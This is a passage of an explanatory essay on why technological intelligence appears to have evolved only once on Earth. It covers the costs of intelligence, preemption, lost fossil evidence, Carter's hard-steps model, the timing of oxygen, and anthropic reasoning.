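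Her preferred solution is sexual selection, in which a burdensome trait spreads because it attracts mates, as the peacock's tail does. Which trait becomes attractive is largely arbitrary, so an exaggerated brain could be as unusual as the peacock's tail. This would explain why human intelligence went far beyond what survival seemed to require. However, women and men have similar abilities, unlike peacocks and peahens, which look very different, so the idea works only if both sexes chose mates for intelligence. It would also mean that intelligence evolved as an ornament and only by luck proved useful for building technology such as radio telescopes.

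### Hands, land and fire

An animal gains less from extra intelligence if its body can't make use of it. The biologist E. O. Wilson argued in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012) that a species needs several things before it can develop technology. *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition*, a Scientific American article by the anthropologist Cadell Last, lists them as life on land, a large body, grasping hands, and a diet of meat followed by the control of fire. Wilson thought technology beyond simple stone tools requires fire, which rules out animals that live underwater. He also thought a small animal cannot carry a human-sized brain, and gave this as one reason leafcutter ants have farmed for 20 million years without advancing further.

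Wilson attributed human uniqueness to "the extreme improbability of the preadaptations", so his explanation involves both drawbacks and improbable innovations. The table compares some animals known for complex cognition against the bodily requirements.

| Animals | Live on land | Large body | Can grasp objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great apes | Yes | Yes | With hands |
| Elephants | Yes | Yes | With a trunk |
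| Monkeys that use stone tools | Yes | No | With hands |
| Crows and parrots | Yes | No | With bill and feet |
| Dolphins | No | Yes | Poorly, with the mouth |
| Octopuses | No | A few species | With arms |

Wilson's four requirements explain well why dolphins and octopuses have no technology. They are less convincing for crows and parrots, whose densely packed neurons fit more processing into a small brain. They don't explain at all why great apes and elephants have none, since these animals live on land, are large and can handle objects. Three of the four requirements are therefore not especially improbable, at least once there are mammals.

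That leaves meat and fire. Chimpanzees hunt, but only humans control fire. Unlike having hands, keeping a fire going takes planning and some understanding of fuel. Apes may therefore lack fire because they lack the intelligence that Wilson used fire to help explain.

Last accepts the need for some kind of grasping limb and doubts that a very small animal could reach human-level intelligence. But he points out that we know of only one successful route, so we can't tell which parts of it were necessary. Meat may not be the richest food on another planet, and we have no evidence about whether an underwater species could find a substitute for fire.

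### Preemption

Biologists have long suspected that early successes can block later ones. Charles Darwin suggested in a letter that life no longer arises from nonliving matter because any new living matter would be "instantly devoured or absorbed". Conway Morris calls the first occupant's advantage incumbency, and it gives him an answer to critics who ask why some supposedly inevitable trait evolved only once.

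Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, worked out how this could happen in one case. The ability to get energy from light evolved only twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a pigment called retinal, both very long ago. The researchers modeled how much energy each system captures relative to the light it receives and to the protein a cell has to build.

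Chlorophyll systems are large and take many resources to build, but they get more energy out of each photon and perform better in dim light. Retinal systems consist of one small protein, so they take few resources to build and perform better in bright light. The two perform equally well at about 186 micromoles of photons per square meter per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight. A new system would start out crude and face a well-adapted competitor at every light level. The model also roughly predicts the light level above which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean. That supports its account of how the two systems share the light, but it doesn't show that any third system ever began to evolve and failed.

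For technology, humans would block a second species, even without noticing it, by taking over the places and resources it would need. According to Dornhaus, domesticated mammals now outweigh wild land mammals by about ten to one. If chimpanzees began to improve their tools from one generation to the next, they would be doing it in the shrinking forests that people have left them. Mills and colleagues also describe a version in which the first lineage destroys the conditions that produced it, as living things did when they filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made it impossible for life to start again in the same way.

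Preemption also affects whether to count chances per species, as Mayr did, or per planet, as Sagan did. Dornhaus notes that if the first species to succeed ends every other species' chances, Earth may have had only one chance, which favors counting per planet.

But a successful innovator does not always exclude its neighbors. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that the citrate users in Lenski's experiment lived together with nonusers for more than 10,000 generations. The nonusers lived partly on carbon compounds that the citrate users released. Crows and macaques similarly live on food that people throw away. Mills and colleagues report that when some biologists proposed that the ancestors of modern complex cells had outcompeted all similar cells, others called the idea "ecologically naive".

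The fossil record gives preemption some indirect support. In a recent study of 96 traits of mollusks, such as snails and clams, UC Davis reports that 46 appeared in the first 96 million years and 50 in the following 444 million, so new ones became about four times rarer. Unique traits became more frequent again after mass extinctions. We would expect this if established species had been suppressing new designs, but the researchers suggest that difficult conditions after an extinction could also favor unusual traits.

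### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are the best candidate for a rival that humans eliminated. They had brains as large as ours, made complex stone tools and used fire. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread through Europe. Mills and colleagues note that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

The timing is suggestive, but there are other possible causes. Neanderthal populations were small and scattered. In 2019 Vaesen and colleagues used population models to show that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random fluctuations in births and deaths might have been enough to wipe them out without competition from modern humans. The two groups also interbred, so modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals instead of replacing them all.

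Even if humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction, that would show only that a technological species can eliminate close relatives. Neanderthals shared an ancestor with us more than half a million years ago, and that ancestor already had a large brain and made tools. If it had also started to improve its technology from generation to generation, then Neanderthals and modern humans inherited a single innovation. If the two lineages started doing so separately, the step was probably not very hard for a hominin. Either way, we would learn little about the chances of crows or elephants taking the same step.

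### How long a second species would take

Preemption can explain the lack of a second technological species only since the first one appeared. Suppose that, without any interference, a new technological species would arise somewhere on Earth once every 50 million years on average, and that the chance stays constant over time. The chance of at least one arising in a period of t million years is then:

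P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−t/50)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 0.3 million years, so the chance that a rival would have appeared in that time is 1 − e^(−0.006), or about 0.6 percent. Counting from the first stone tools, about 3 million years ago, raises the chance to only about 6 percent. We therefore shouldn't expect to see a rival today, whether or not humans are blocking one, and the lack of rivals is almost no evidence that humans preempted them or that technology is improbable.

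The time before humans is more informative, because no technological species was around to interfere. The chance that no animal would have developed technology before us depends on how long animals capable of taking the last step had existed. With an average wait of 50 million years, that chance is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, if they had existed for 20 million years, and e^(−4), or about 2 percent, if they had existed for 200 million years. The table repeats the calculation for other average waits.

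| Average wait for a technological species | Second species within 0.3 million years | None in 20 million years | None in 200 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million years | 3% | 14% | 1 in 500 million |
| 50 million years | 0.6% | 67% | 2% |
| 200 million years | 0.15% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 billion years | 0.03% | 98% | 82% |

If technological intelligence can evolve only from land animals with complex cognition and good hands, suitable animals probably haven't existed for much more than 20 million years. Its absence before humans is then unsurprising, even if it evolves fairly easily from such animals. If small dinosaurs with grasping hands were already suitable, the wait was much longer. The chance of technological intelligence evolving probably also rose over time, because the number of suitable lineages seems to have grown.

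A species that blocks all later ones will always find itself without predecessors, so the lack of earlier civilizations doesn't show how easily technology evolves. The calculation is still useful because the length of the wait is evidence. If technology evolved easily, the first species to develop it would usually find that suitable animals had appeared only recently.

### Lost evidence

Perhaps technological intelligence did evolve before and we have missed it. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij (2006) compared 23 innovations that biologists consider unique with 55 that evolved repeatedly. The unique ones were significantly older, and most date from more than half a billion years ago. He argued that many of them probably also evolved several times, but that extinction and gaps in the fossil record have hidden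 the other cases.

To see how easily evidence could disappear, he looked at innovations that had evolved repeatedly in more recent times, such as the labral tooth, a shell spike that some predatory sea snails use on their prey. According to Mills and colleagues, 50 to 75 percent of the groups with a fossil record that had separately evolved such an innovation contained five or fewer species. A group that small can easily die out without leaving a fossil. Two closely related lineages can also evolve the same innovation, and after enough time their genes may no longer show that it happened twice.

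A living amoeba shows how a second origin might go unnoticed. Algae and plants inherited their photosynthetic structures from an ancestor that absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. Then they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Researchers know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues point out that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out in the Precambrian, paleontologists would almost certainly not have recognized a second origin.

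The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler objected in 1986 that traits depending on many genes rarely vanish without leaving signs in an animal's descendants. The objection is fair for lineages that survive, but a lineage that dies out leaves no descendants to examine.

Vermeij's evidence is much weaker for technology. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, human language was the exception among his unique innovations because it is so recent. Most reasons to expect that other cases were lost apply only to very old events. Even for the older innovations, age doesn't clearly favor lost evidence over preemption, since they have also had the longest time to spread and prevent similar innovations from evolving.

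If an earlier technological species existed, we have also missed much more than a few shells. Hominins left enormous numbers of durable stone tools, and their fossils include a series of relatives with increasingly large brains. Another technological species would probably have had such relatives, but paleontologists haven't found a comparable series in older rocks. A small population that used wood and lasted 100,000 years could easily have escaped notice, but it would not be a clear case of technological intelligence.

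An industrial civilization should be easier to detect, although Mills and colleagues argue that its chemical and material traces might be absent or hard to distinguish from natural ones after many millions of years. They add that paleontologists have hardly looked. But when people began to industrialize, they found thick coal seams about 300 million years old near the surface. An earlier species that burned coal on our scale within the last few million years would probably have used up many of them. This argument is weaker for earlier periods, because erosion has since exposed seams that were once too deep to reach. Evidence of an earlier civilization may therefore have been lost, but nothing found so far suggests that one existed.

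### Whether a niche can have a single occupant

Lineweaver draws a stronger conclusion from the single case. He thinks a general category with only one known member is a contradiction, so the niche humans occupy is not a general "intelligence niche" that other species might fill.

Lenski's flasks are a good test of this claim because we know what was in them. All twelve contained plenty of citrate, but no population could eat it for 31,500 generations. Then one evolved the ability. The opportunity was general, since every flask had the food and many cultures evolved to use citrate when other experimenters made it the main food. Yet by Lineweaver's reasoning, citrate use was a peculiarity of that one population. A niche can be general even if it has only one occupant or stays empty for a very long time.

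So the claim does not hold as a general rule. But researchers could measure the citrate before any of the bacteria used it, whereas nobody has a way to measure an intelligence niche apart from the species that occupies it. This difference helps Lineweaver's argument. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus* raises the possibility that some evolutionary one-offs are tied to peculiar surroundings. If the circumstances that made technology useful to hominins were just as peculiar, Lineweaver would be right that the niche is not general, but a single case can't show whether they were.

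He also argues that since our closest relatives, which are all on Earth, lack human-like intelligence, we should expect it even less from aliens, who share none of our history. He confuses ancestry with way of life. Species that face similar problems can resemble each other more than they resemble their relatives. The closest living relatives of dolphins and other whales are hippopotamuses, but a dolphin's body looks far more like that of an ichthyosaur, an extinct marine reptile.

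Lineweaver, who argues that heads evolved only once, concedes that the first animals with heads might have preempted any later evolution of heads, though he says this would be difficult to establish. The first technological species could likewise suppress later ones, although humans have had very little time to do so.

### Findings that would favor each explanation

The explanations predict different things about animals, genes and rocks, so future evidence could raise or lower the odds of each.

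| Explanation | What would favor it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable innovation | A change unique to humans that technology depends on, and that works only after several other unusual changes | A distant lineage that evolved open-ended cumulative culture on its own |
| Cost | Wild animals in which the cleverest individuals leave fewer offspring, except where food or help with the young is plentiful | Many suitable species that could easily afford more intelligence and would clearly gain from it, but don't evolve it |
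| Preemption | Animals that develop richer tool traditions where humans are absent and lose them where humans arrive | Proof that many suitable animals lived for hundreds of millions of years before humans without developing technology |
| Lost evidence | Worked objects or industrial chemicals in rocks far older than the first hominins | Thorough searches of well-preserved rocks from many periods that find neither |

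Some of these tests are already possible. Primatologists could compare chimpanzee tool use in remote and disturbed forests, though a loss of tool traditions near people would not show that the chimpanzees had been on their way to technology. Geneticists can compare human genomes with those of Neanderthals and living apes, but they would still have to show what the differences do.

The drawbacks of intelligence and the improbability of the innovation are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a step whose drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits will also rarely happen. We can separate them by asking whether better conditions would make such steps more likely. If the drawbacks were the obstacle, richer food, safer surroundings or more help with the young should make further steps toward technology more common. If the obstacle was a rare combination of changes, animals could have all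 of these advantages for millions of years and still not take the last step.

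## What the timing of evolution can show

If the last step to technology required a rare combination of changes, it should usually take a very long time to happen after suitable animals appear. The dates of the main events in Earth's history might therefore show how hard it was for something like humans to evolve. But those dates are difficult to interpret because we only have them from a planet where humans did evolve.

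Every technological species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers exist only where the conditions for observers were met. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine it in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* because some arguments that human-level AI is feasible start from the fact that evolution produced us. They compare the possibility that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. Either way, anyone who studies their own species' history will find an unbroken line of successful ancestors.

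### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that human-like observers are very unlikely to evolve on any given planet, even a suitable one. As Mills and colleagues explain, he compared three lengths of time: how long observers took to appear on Earth, how long Earth can support life, and how long observers would take to appear on average if a planet had unlimited time. The last of these is unknown, and he tried to infer it from the other two:

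1. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, which is a large fraction of the time the Sun allows.
2. Biology determines how long observers take to evolve, and nuclear physics determines how long the Sun lasts. Nothing connects the two, so the average time to evolve observers could be thousands of times shorter or longer than the Sun's lifetime. It would be a coincidence if they were similar.
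3. If the average were much shorter, observers would usually find themselves on a young planet, and we don't.
4. If the average were much longer, most planets would never have observers. The few that did would have to produce them before time ran out, so those observers would see what we see.

Carter concluded that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve, on average, than Earth's habitable period. He did not claim to have proved this, because his argument assumes we don't know how long evolution takes. Someone with good independent evidence that intelligence usually evolves in about 5 billion years could accept the similarity to Earth's habitable period as a coincidence.

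The claim that we would find ourselves on a young planet if evolution were fast also assumes that nothing delayed evolution. Carter wrote that it was "hard to think of any particular reason" for a great delay. Many geologists disagree, and most of the later dispute is about this assumption.

### The hard-steps model

Carter proposed that evolution has to pass through several steps, some of them hard. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row with an ordinary die, which is easy with hundreds of throws but counts as hard with only a dozen.

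Suppose a planet is habitable for a time T and needs one hard step for intelligence to evolve, which has a small constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. Most planets never complete the step. Among those that do so within T, the share that have completed it by t is about λt / λT, or t/T, which doesn't depend on λ.

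With n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by t is close to λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ/n!. Dividing this by the same expression for T cancels all the rates again:

P(all n steps done by t, given that they were done by T) = (t/T)^n

On the successful planets, the dates of the steps are spread like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 pieces, including one before the earliest step and one after the last, and all the pieces have the same average length:

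expected gap = T / (n + 1)

The time left after the last step should therefore be about as long as a typical gap between steps. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left by recent estimates, which makes T about 5.6 billion years and t/T about 0.8. Carter originally used the Sun's whole lifetime of about 10 billion years, which made t/T about 0.45. The table shows how much the choice of T changes the results.

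| Hard steps (n) | Chance of finishing by now if T is 5.6 billion years | Average gap if T is 5.6 billion years | Chance of finishing by now if T is 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years | 45% |
| 2 | 64% | 1.9 billion years | 20% |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years | 4% |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 billion years | 0.4% |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 billion years | 0.007% |

This is why Carter first allowed only one or two hard steps and later raised his estimate to between four and eight. Watson's (2008) best guess was about four.

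These estimates are loose. The formula gives the chance of finishing by now. The chance of finishing at almost exactly this point is highest with four or five steps, but it is still about half as high with one step or twelve. Evidence from a single planet is enough to rule out hundreds of hard steps but hardly enough to distinguish two from eight.

Researchers have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that the predicted power law fits the ages at which cancer appears, and that researchers sometimes use it to infer how many rare mutations a cancer needs. They can do this because they have data on many patients, whereas Earth is the only planet for which we have comparable data.

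### Why the gaps do not show how hard each step was

A step in evolution that took a billion years was not necessarily harder than one that took half a billion. The economist Robin Hanson explained why in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), using the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear about the person only if they open all five in time.

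In one successful run, the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out as quick, but the other three took almost the same time, although one is 100 times as hard as another. Even if the hardest lock took a million years on average, its time in successful runs would still be about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because we only see times from people who opened every lock before time ran out.

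This also weakens a popular argument that life must be common because it appeared early on Earth. In a critique for Inference, Lineweaver compares us to a crow 40 minutes into a 50-minute session with puzzles of unknown difficulty. The crow solved the origin of life quickly and human-like intelligence only a moment ago, so Lineweaver infers that the first puzzle is easy and the second is hard. That would be reasonable if we saw every crow, but the quick solution is less informative if we see only crows that solved all the puzzles. If planets must complete four hard steps within 5.6 billion years, the earliest step would fall within the first 400 million years on about 26 percent of the planets that succeed.

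Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion about the origin of life. They describe a formula that Brewer published in 2008 for the chance that life starts at a given date, given that it starts before observers appear. If life began 0.5 billion years after Earth formed, the best-fitting rate is about two origins per billion years, but that rate makes the date only 3.3 times as likely as a rate close to zero does. Early life is therefore some evidence that life starts easily, but it cannot rule out that life starts very rarely.

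### Estimating the waiting times

Carter and Hanson assumed that certain steps were hard and asked how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose specific steps and asked how long each would take on average. They used up to four steps, which were the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. In their main calculations, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will remain so for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence roughly now.

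They used Bayesian analysis, which begins with a prior, the probability assigned to each possible value before looking at the data. Since nobody knows even roughly how long these steps take, they gave equal probability to every power of ten between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10^10 billion years. They then updated on the dates and corrected for the fact that we could observe them only if every step had happened in time.

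The table shows how much probability they assigned to rates at which a planet like Earth would have more than a given chance of reaching the final step.

| Steps included | More than 1%: before the dates | After | More than one in a trillion: before the dates | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, cells with a nucleus, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 6% |
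| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

On these assumptions intelligent life is almost certainly rare, but much of that result comes from the prior. The dates show that none of the longer steps typically takes only a few million years, because then it would have happened sooner. But they fit an average wait of 100 billion years about as well as one of a billion billion years. The dates leave roughly ten powers of ten open for the average wait, and about nine of those are longer than 10 billion years. Very slow rates end up with most of the probability because the prior covers so many powers of ten in that range.

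Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by lowering the maximum average wait they allowed for each step. With all four steps included, they had to lower it to about 4 billion years before there was a 50 percent probability that intelligence had more than a 10 percent chance of evolving. They consider that maximum unrealistically low, because a step might need an exact combination of many rare changes. For example, a random search for the folded shape of a chain of 300 amino acids would take far longer than the age of the universe.

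That worry is reasonable for the origin of life, which had no natural selection to guide it at first, but less convincing for intelligence, where selection could favor partial progress. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think language evolved gradually under selection, as the eye did. Someone who accepts that view has reason to use a much lower cap for the last step, and the dates can't prove them wrong.

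New evidence could change the result more decisively than an argument about priors. Proof that life arose twice independently on Earth, or that it began within about 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable, would rule out the slowest rates for the origin of life. But finding cells with a nucleus from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than 1 trillion years for such cells to evolve.

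Lineweaver objects to the choice of steps. Sex and cells with a nucleus mattered in our own lineage, but he sees no reason to expect them on other planets. He compares this approach to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to estimate when the same shift will happen elsewhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if much easier routes to intelligence existed, we should expect to have taken one of them. This weakens the case for many easy alternatives, but it assumes that we are typical of intelligent species.

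### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose the kind of delay that Carter found hard to imagine. In their account, there were no hard steps, and each major step happened fairly soon after Earth's environment permitted it. They propose that the environment became suitable for humans only late in the planet's history.

Their main example is oxygen. The air held almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, when some of the oxygen made by photosynthetic bacteria began to accumulate. The level then stayed far below today's for a long time, and settled near it only about 420 to 400 million years ago. Humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and open fires need about 88 percent. By this standard, people could have lived on Earth for only about the last 9 percent of its history.

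The case is less clear for earlier steps. Cells with a nucleus probably needed only a trace of oxygen, which Earth has had since oxygen first rose. Animals need more, perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of today's level, and by some estimates the air had enough for hundreds of millions of years before they appear in the fossil record. Mills and colleagues also discuss cooling seas, land area and nutrients as possible limits, and they do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They explain why some steps happened only once by preemption and lost evidence rather than by improbability.

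Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007. He accepted that if the wait for oxygen had nothing to do with life, the usable period would be much shorter, with room for only one or two hard steps. But he thought oxygen was more likely a product of evolution. On his account, sex sped up evolution, more varied organisms appeared, and their buried remains kept carbon from recombining with oxygen. If that is right, the late arrival of oxygen may be a consequence of hard steps.

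Mills and colleagues answer that once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed, oxygen may have been bound to rise eventually. The early rise takes only about 100,000 years in some models and hundreds of millions of years in others. It remains unclear whether this kind of photosynthesis was itself hard to evolve. Oxygen levels can't settle that question, because the process evolved before there was much oxygen.

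Even if oxygen fully explains why humans didn't appear earlier, there could still have been a hard step afterward. If the window in which humans could evolve opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we arrived 29 percent of the way through it. With one hard step in that window, the chance of arriving this early is also 29 percent, which is unremarkable. With two it is 8 percent, and with four it is less than 1 percent.

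Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a similar case, in which intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates lived on land and the step before it could not occur until oxygen had risen. Fast rates became more probable, but more than 60 percent of the probability remained on rates at which intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Since they kept the same kind of prior, this mainly shows that a delay doesn't rule out hard steps.

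### Hanson's reply

Hanson's 2025 reply, the blog post *Life Without Hard Steps?*, distinguishes four ways a step can happen. It may happen once the environment permits it, after a roughly fixed time, or through a search that succeeds at a constant low rate. Or a planet may get only one chance at it. Hanson accepts that each known step on Earth might have waited for the right environment. But he thinks Mills and colleagues leave three facts unexplained: the major steps are roughly evenly spaced, Earth will stay habitable for about as long as the gaps between them, and we see no signs of alien civilizations.

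The even spacing is weaker evidence for the hard-steps model than it seems. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. But the model predicts gaps that are equal only on average. For five steps, their standard deviation should be about 85 percent of the mean, or about 0.7 billion years, so the real gaps are more regular than the model predicts.

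Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the steps. Carter's list of six includes sex, which the list of five leaves out, while Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out photosynthesis and animals. Hanson and Watson proposed using even spacing to identify hard steps. If researchers choose steps partly because they are evenly spaced, the spacing isn't strong evidence that the steps were hard.

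The match between the gaps and the remaining time is harder to dismiss, since nobody chose when the Sun will make Earth too hot. Under the environmental model, the match is a coincidence, but perhaps a mild one. Earth's interior cools and the Sun brightens over billions of years. If slow geological changes controlled when the major steps could happen, gaps within a factor of two or three of the remaining time would not be very surprising. Carter's coincidence was much more striking because he thought the biological timescale could be almost anything.

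Hanson argues that something must make civilizations that spread through space extremely rare, because we should see them if civilizations like ours were common and some of them spread. Without hard steps, the cause would have to be a single-chance step, such as starting with the right kind of planet. Such steps make observers rare without affecting the timing of evolution, because a planet either fails immediately or passes without delay.

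Mills and colleagues discuss this possibility. A planet's mass, composition or orbit might determine from the beginning whether oxygen can accumulate. But they expect technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, so Hanson says their view requires either an extremely unlikely step ahead of us or a reason why civilizations can't spread. They could also answer that astronomers have searched very little of the sky for signals. That explains why we haven't detected a distant radio transmitter, but it doesn't so easily explain why nobody has visibly occupied our part of the galaxy. The absence of visible civilizations therefore suggests that something is rare or difficult, but it doesn't show that the difficulty came before us.

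*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) defends a version of Carter's view. It discusses the model without hard steps but still argues that the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language were bottlenecks. These are close to the two steps Carter suggested in 1983, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. If language was a bottleneck, rising oxygen would explain when it became possible but not why it happened.

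### What astronomers could check

In the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of completing n hard steps grows as T^n, where T is the length of its habitable period. Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, typically last about a trillion years, around 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. If their planets were as suitable as Earth and stayed so throughout, each would be 200², or 40,000, times as likely as Earth to complete two hard steps, and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four. Nearly all observers should then live around red dwarfs, so it is surprising that we orbit the Sun.

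Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something must make red dwarf planets less suitable for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000. The cause could be flares, or it could be that these planets may always keep the same side toward their star. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) likewise argues that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us, based on the kind of star we orbit and when we exist in cosmic history. It also considers whether processes inside a planet might end its habitable period long before the star dies, in which case the star's long life would give evolution little extra time.

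Without hard steps, our position is less puzzling. About three-quarters of stars are red dwarfs and roughly one in 13 resembles the Sun, so our position would be only somewhat unusual. If astronomers found that red dwarf planets stay habitable for hundreds of billions of years, this would be strong evidence against several hard steps, unless we happen to be very early. Brewer and colleagues point out that most life around such stars could lie in the far future.

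The atmospheres of Earth-like planets offer another test. If it is hard for life to start, few should show signs of life. If life starts easily but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard to evolve, many should have life but almost none should have oxygen-rich air. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on the older planets. None of these observations would directly measure how hard it is for intelligence to evolve once there are animals.

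### How to reason from our own existence

The arguments so far assume that our existence is no evidence about how common intelligence is, but philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and know all this, but you can't see your room number. How likely is heads? You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is heads now?

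One answer uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in either world would be in your position. Under heads, everyone has a room in the first ten, but under tails only one person in a hundred does. So once you see that your room is in the first ten, heads is 100 times as likely as tails.

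The other adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which possibilities with more observers are more likely, because you were more likely to exist in them. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number exactly cancels this advantage.

| Assumption | Chance of heads before you know the room | Chance of heads once you know it is in the first ten |
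|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

The coin in this example stands for whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, however hard that is, so our own existence doesn't favor either view. We have to look instead at when evolutionary steps happened and at clever animals outside our lineage.

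Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it appears on most living planets, there are about 10^1000 times as many civilizations as there would be if it appeared on only one in 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favored the hard view by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the easy view. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added SIA to their model, it eliminated the extremely slow rates, so their conclusion that intelligence is rare depends on rejecting SIA.

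Shulman and Bostrom think that, under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the date when intelligence evolved on Earth might favor intermediate difficulty over the easiest possible evolution, with intelligence typically taking several billion years and evolving fairly reliably. If intelligence usually appeared within a few million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. SIA also favors explaining the empty sky by obstacles that arise after intelligence evolves, such as civilizations being unable to travel between stars, because these leave room for many observers like us.

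The main objection to SIA is that it settles large factual questions with almost no evidence. It would make us practically certain that the universe is enormous or infinite without any astronomical observations. A problem with SSA is that its answer can depend on the reference class. In the coin toss, if you count only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number no longer favors heads.

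Brewer and colleagues try to avoid both problems. They ask how likely it is that a particular person exists and also that a random draw from all observers picks that person. If there are M observers, the chance that the person exists is proportional to M, while the chance of drawing that person is 1/M. The two cancel, so a larger population gets no bonus. They are left with the chance that the universe contains at least one observer:

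1 − (1 − p)^N

If N is the number of suitable planets and p is the chance that observers arise on each, our existence is evidence only against values of p far below 1/N. Suppose each of the ten thousand billion billion stars that Dawkins mentioned has one suitable planet. The probability that observers arise somewhere would then be the same, to within a factor of two, whether p was one in ten thousand billion billion or one in ten.

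They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the answer, as long as the class is large enough for the question. They support this with worked examples and intuitive arguments, and leave a formal treatment for later. If they are right, the conclusion is close to the one from SSA, and the fossil dates and the evidence from other animals matter. If SIA is right, those facts can adjust the answer but are unlikely to reverse it.

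### The last 6 million years

Shulman and Bostrom use the hard-steps model to infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has happened in the roughly 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the last of n hard steps happened about now, the others should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them also fell in the last 6 million years is about (n − 1) × 6 / 4,500, which is 0.4 percent for four steps and under 1 percent for eight.

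This counts against the idea that, after the split from chimpanzees, humans needed several separate, extremely rare accidents, or even several moderately slow steps. A step that takes 500 million years on average isn't hard by the definition, but it has only about a 1 percent chance of happening within a given 6 million years, and two such steps would be far less likely. Many quick steps, or one very hard one, could have happened in that time.

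In slides for a talk, Shulman lists three ways to reconcile this with the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from animals like these, or it may have taken one hard step from their level. The third possibility is that the early ancestor we share with them happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The hard step would then have come before any of these animals existed, and all of them would have benefited from it.

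The timing is weak evidence that the last step was easy because, as Mussini noted, humans arrived early in the period when clever animals can exist. Almost all of the delay that Carter wanted to explain came before clever animals existed.

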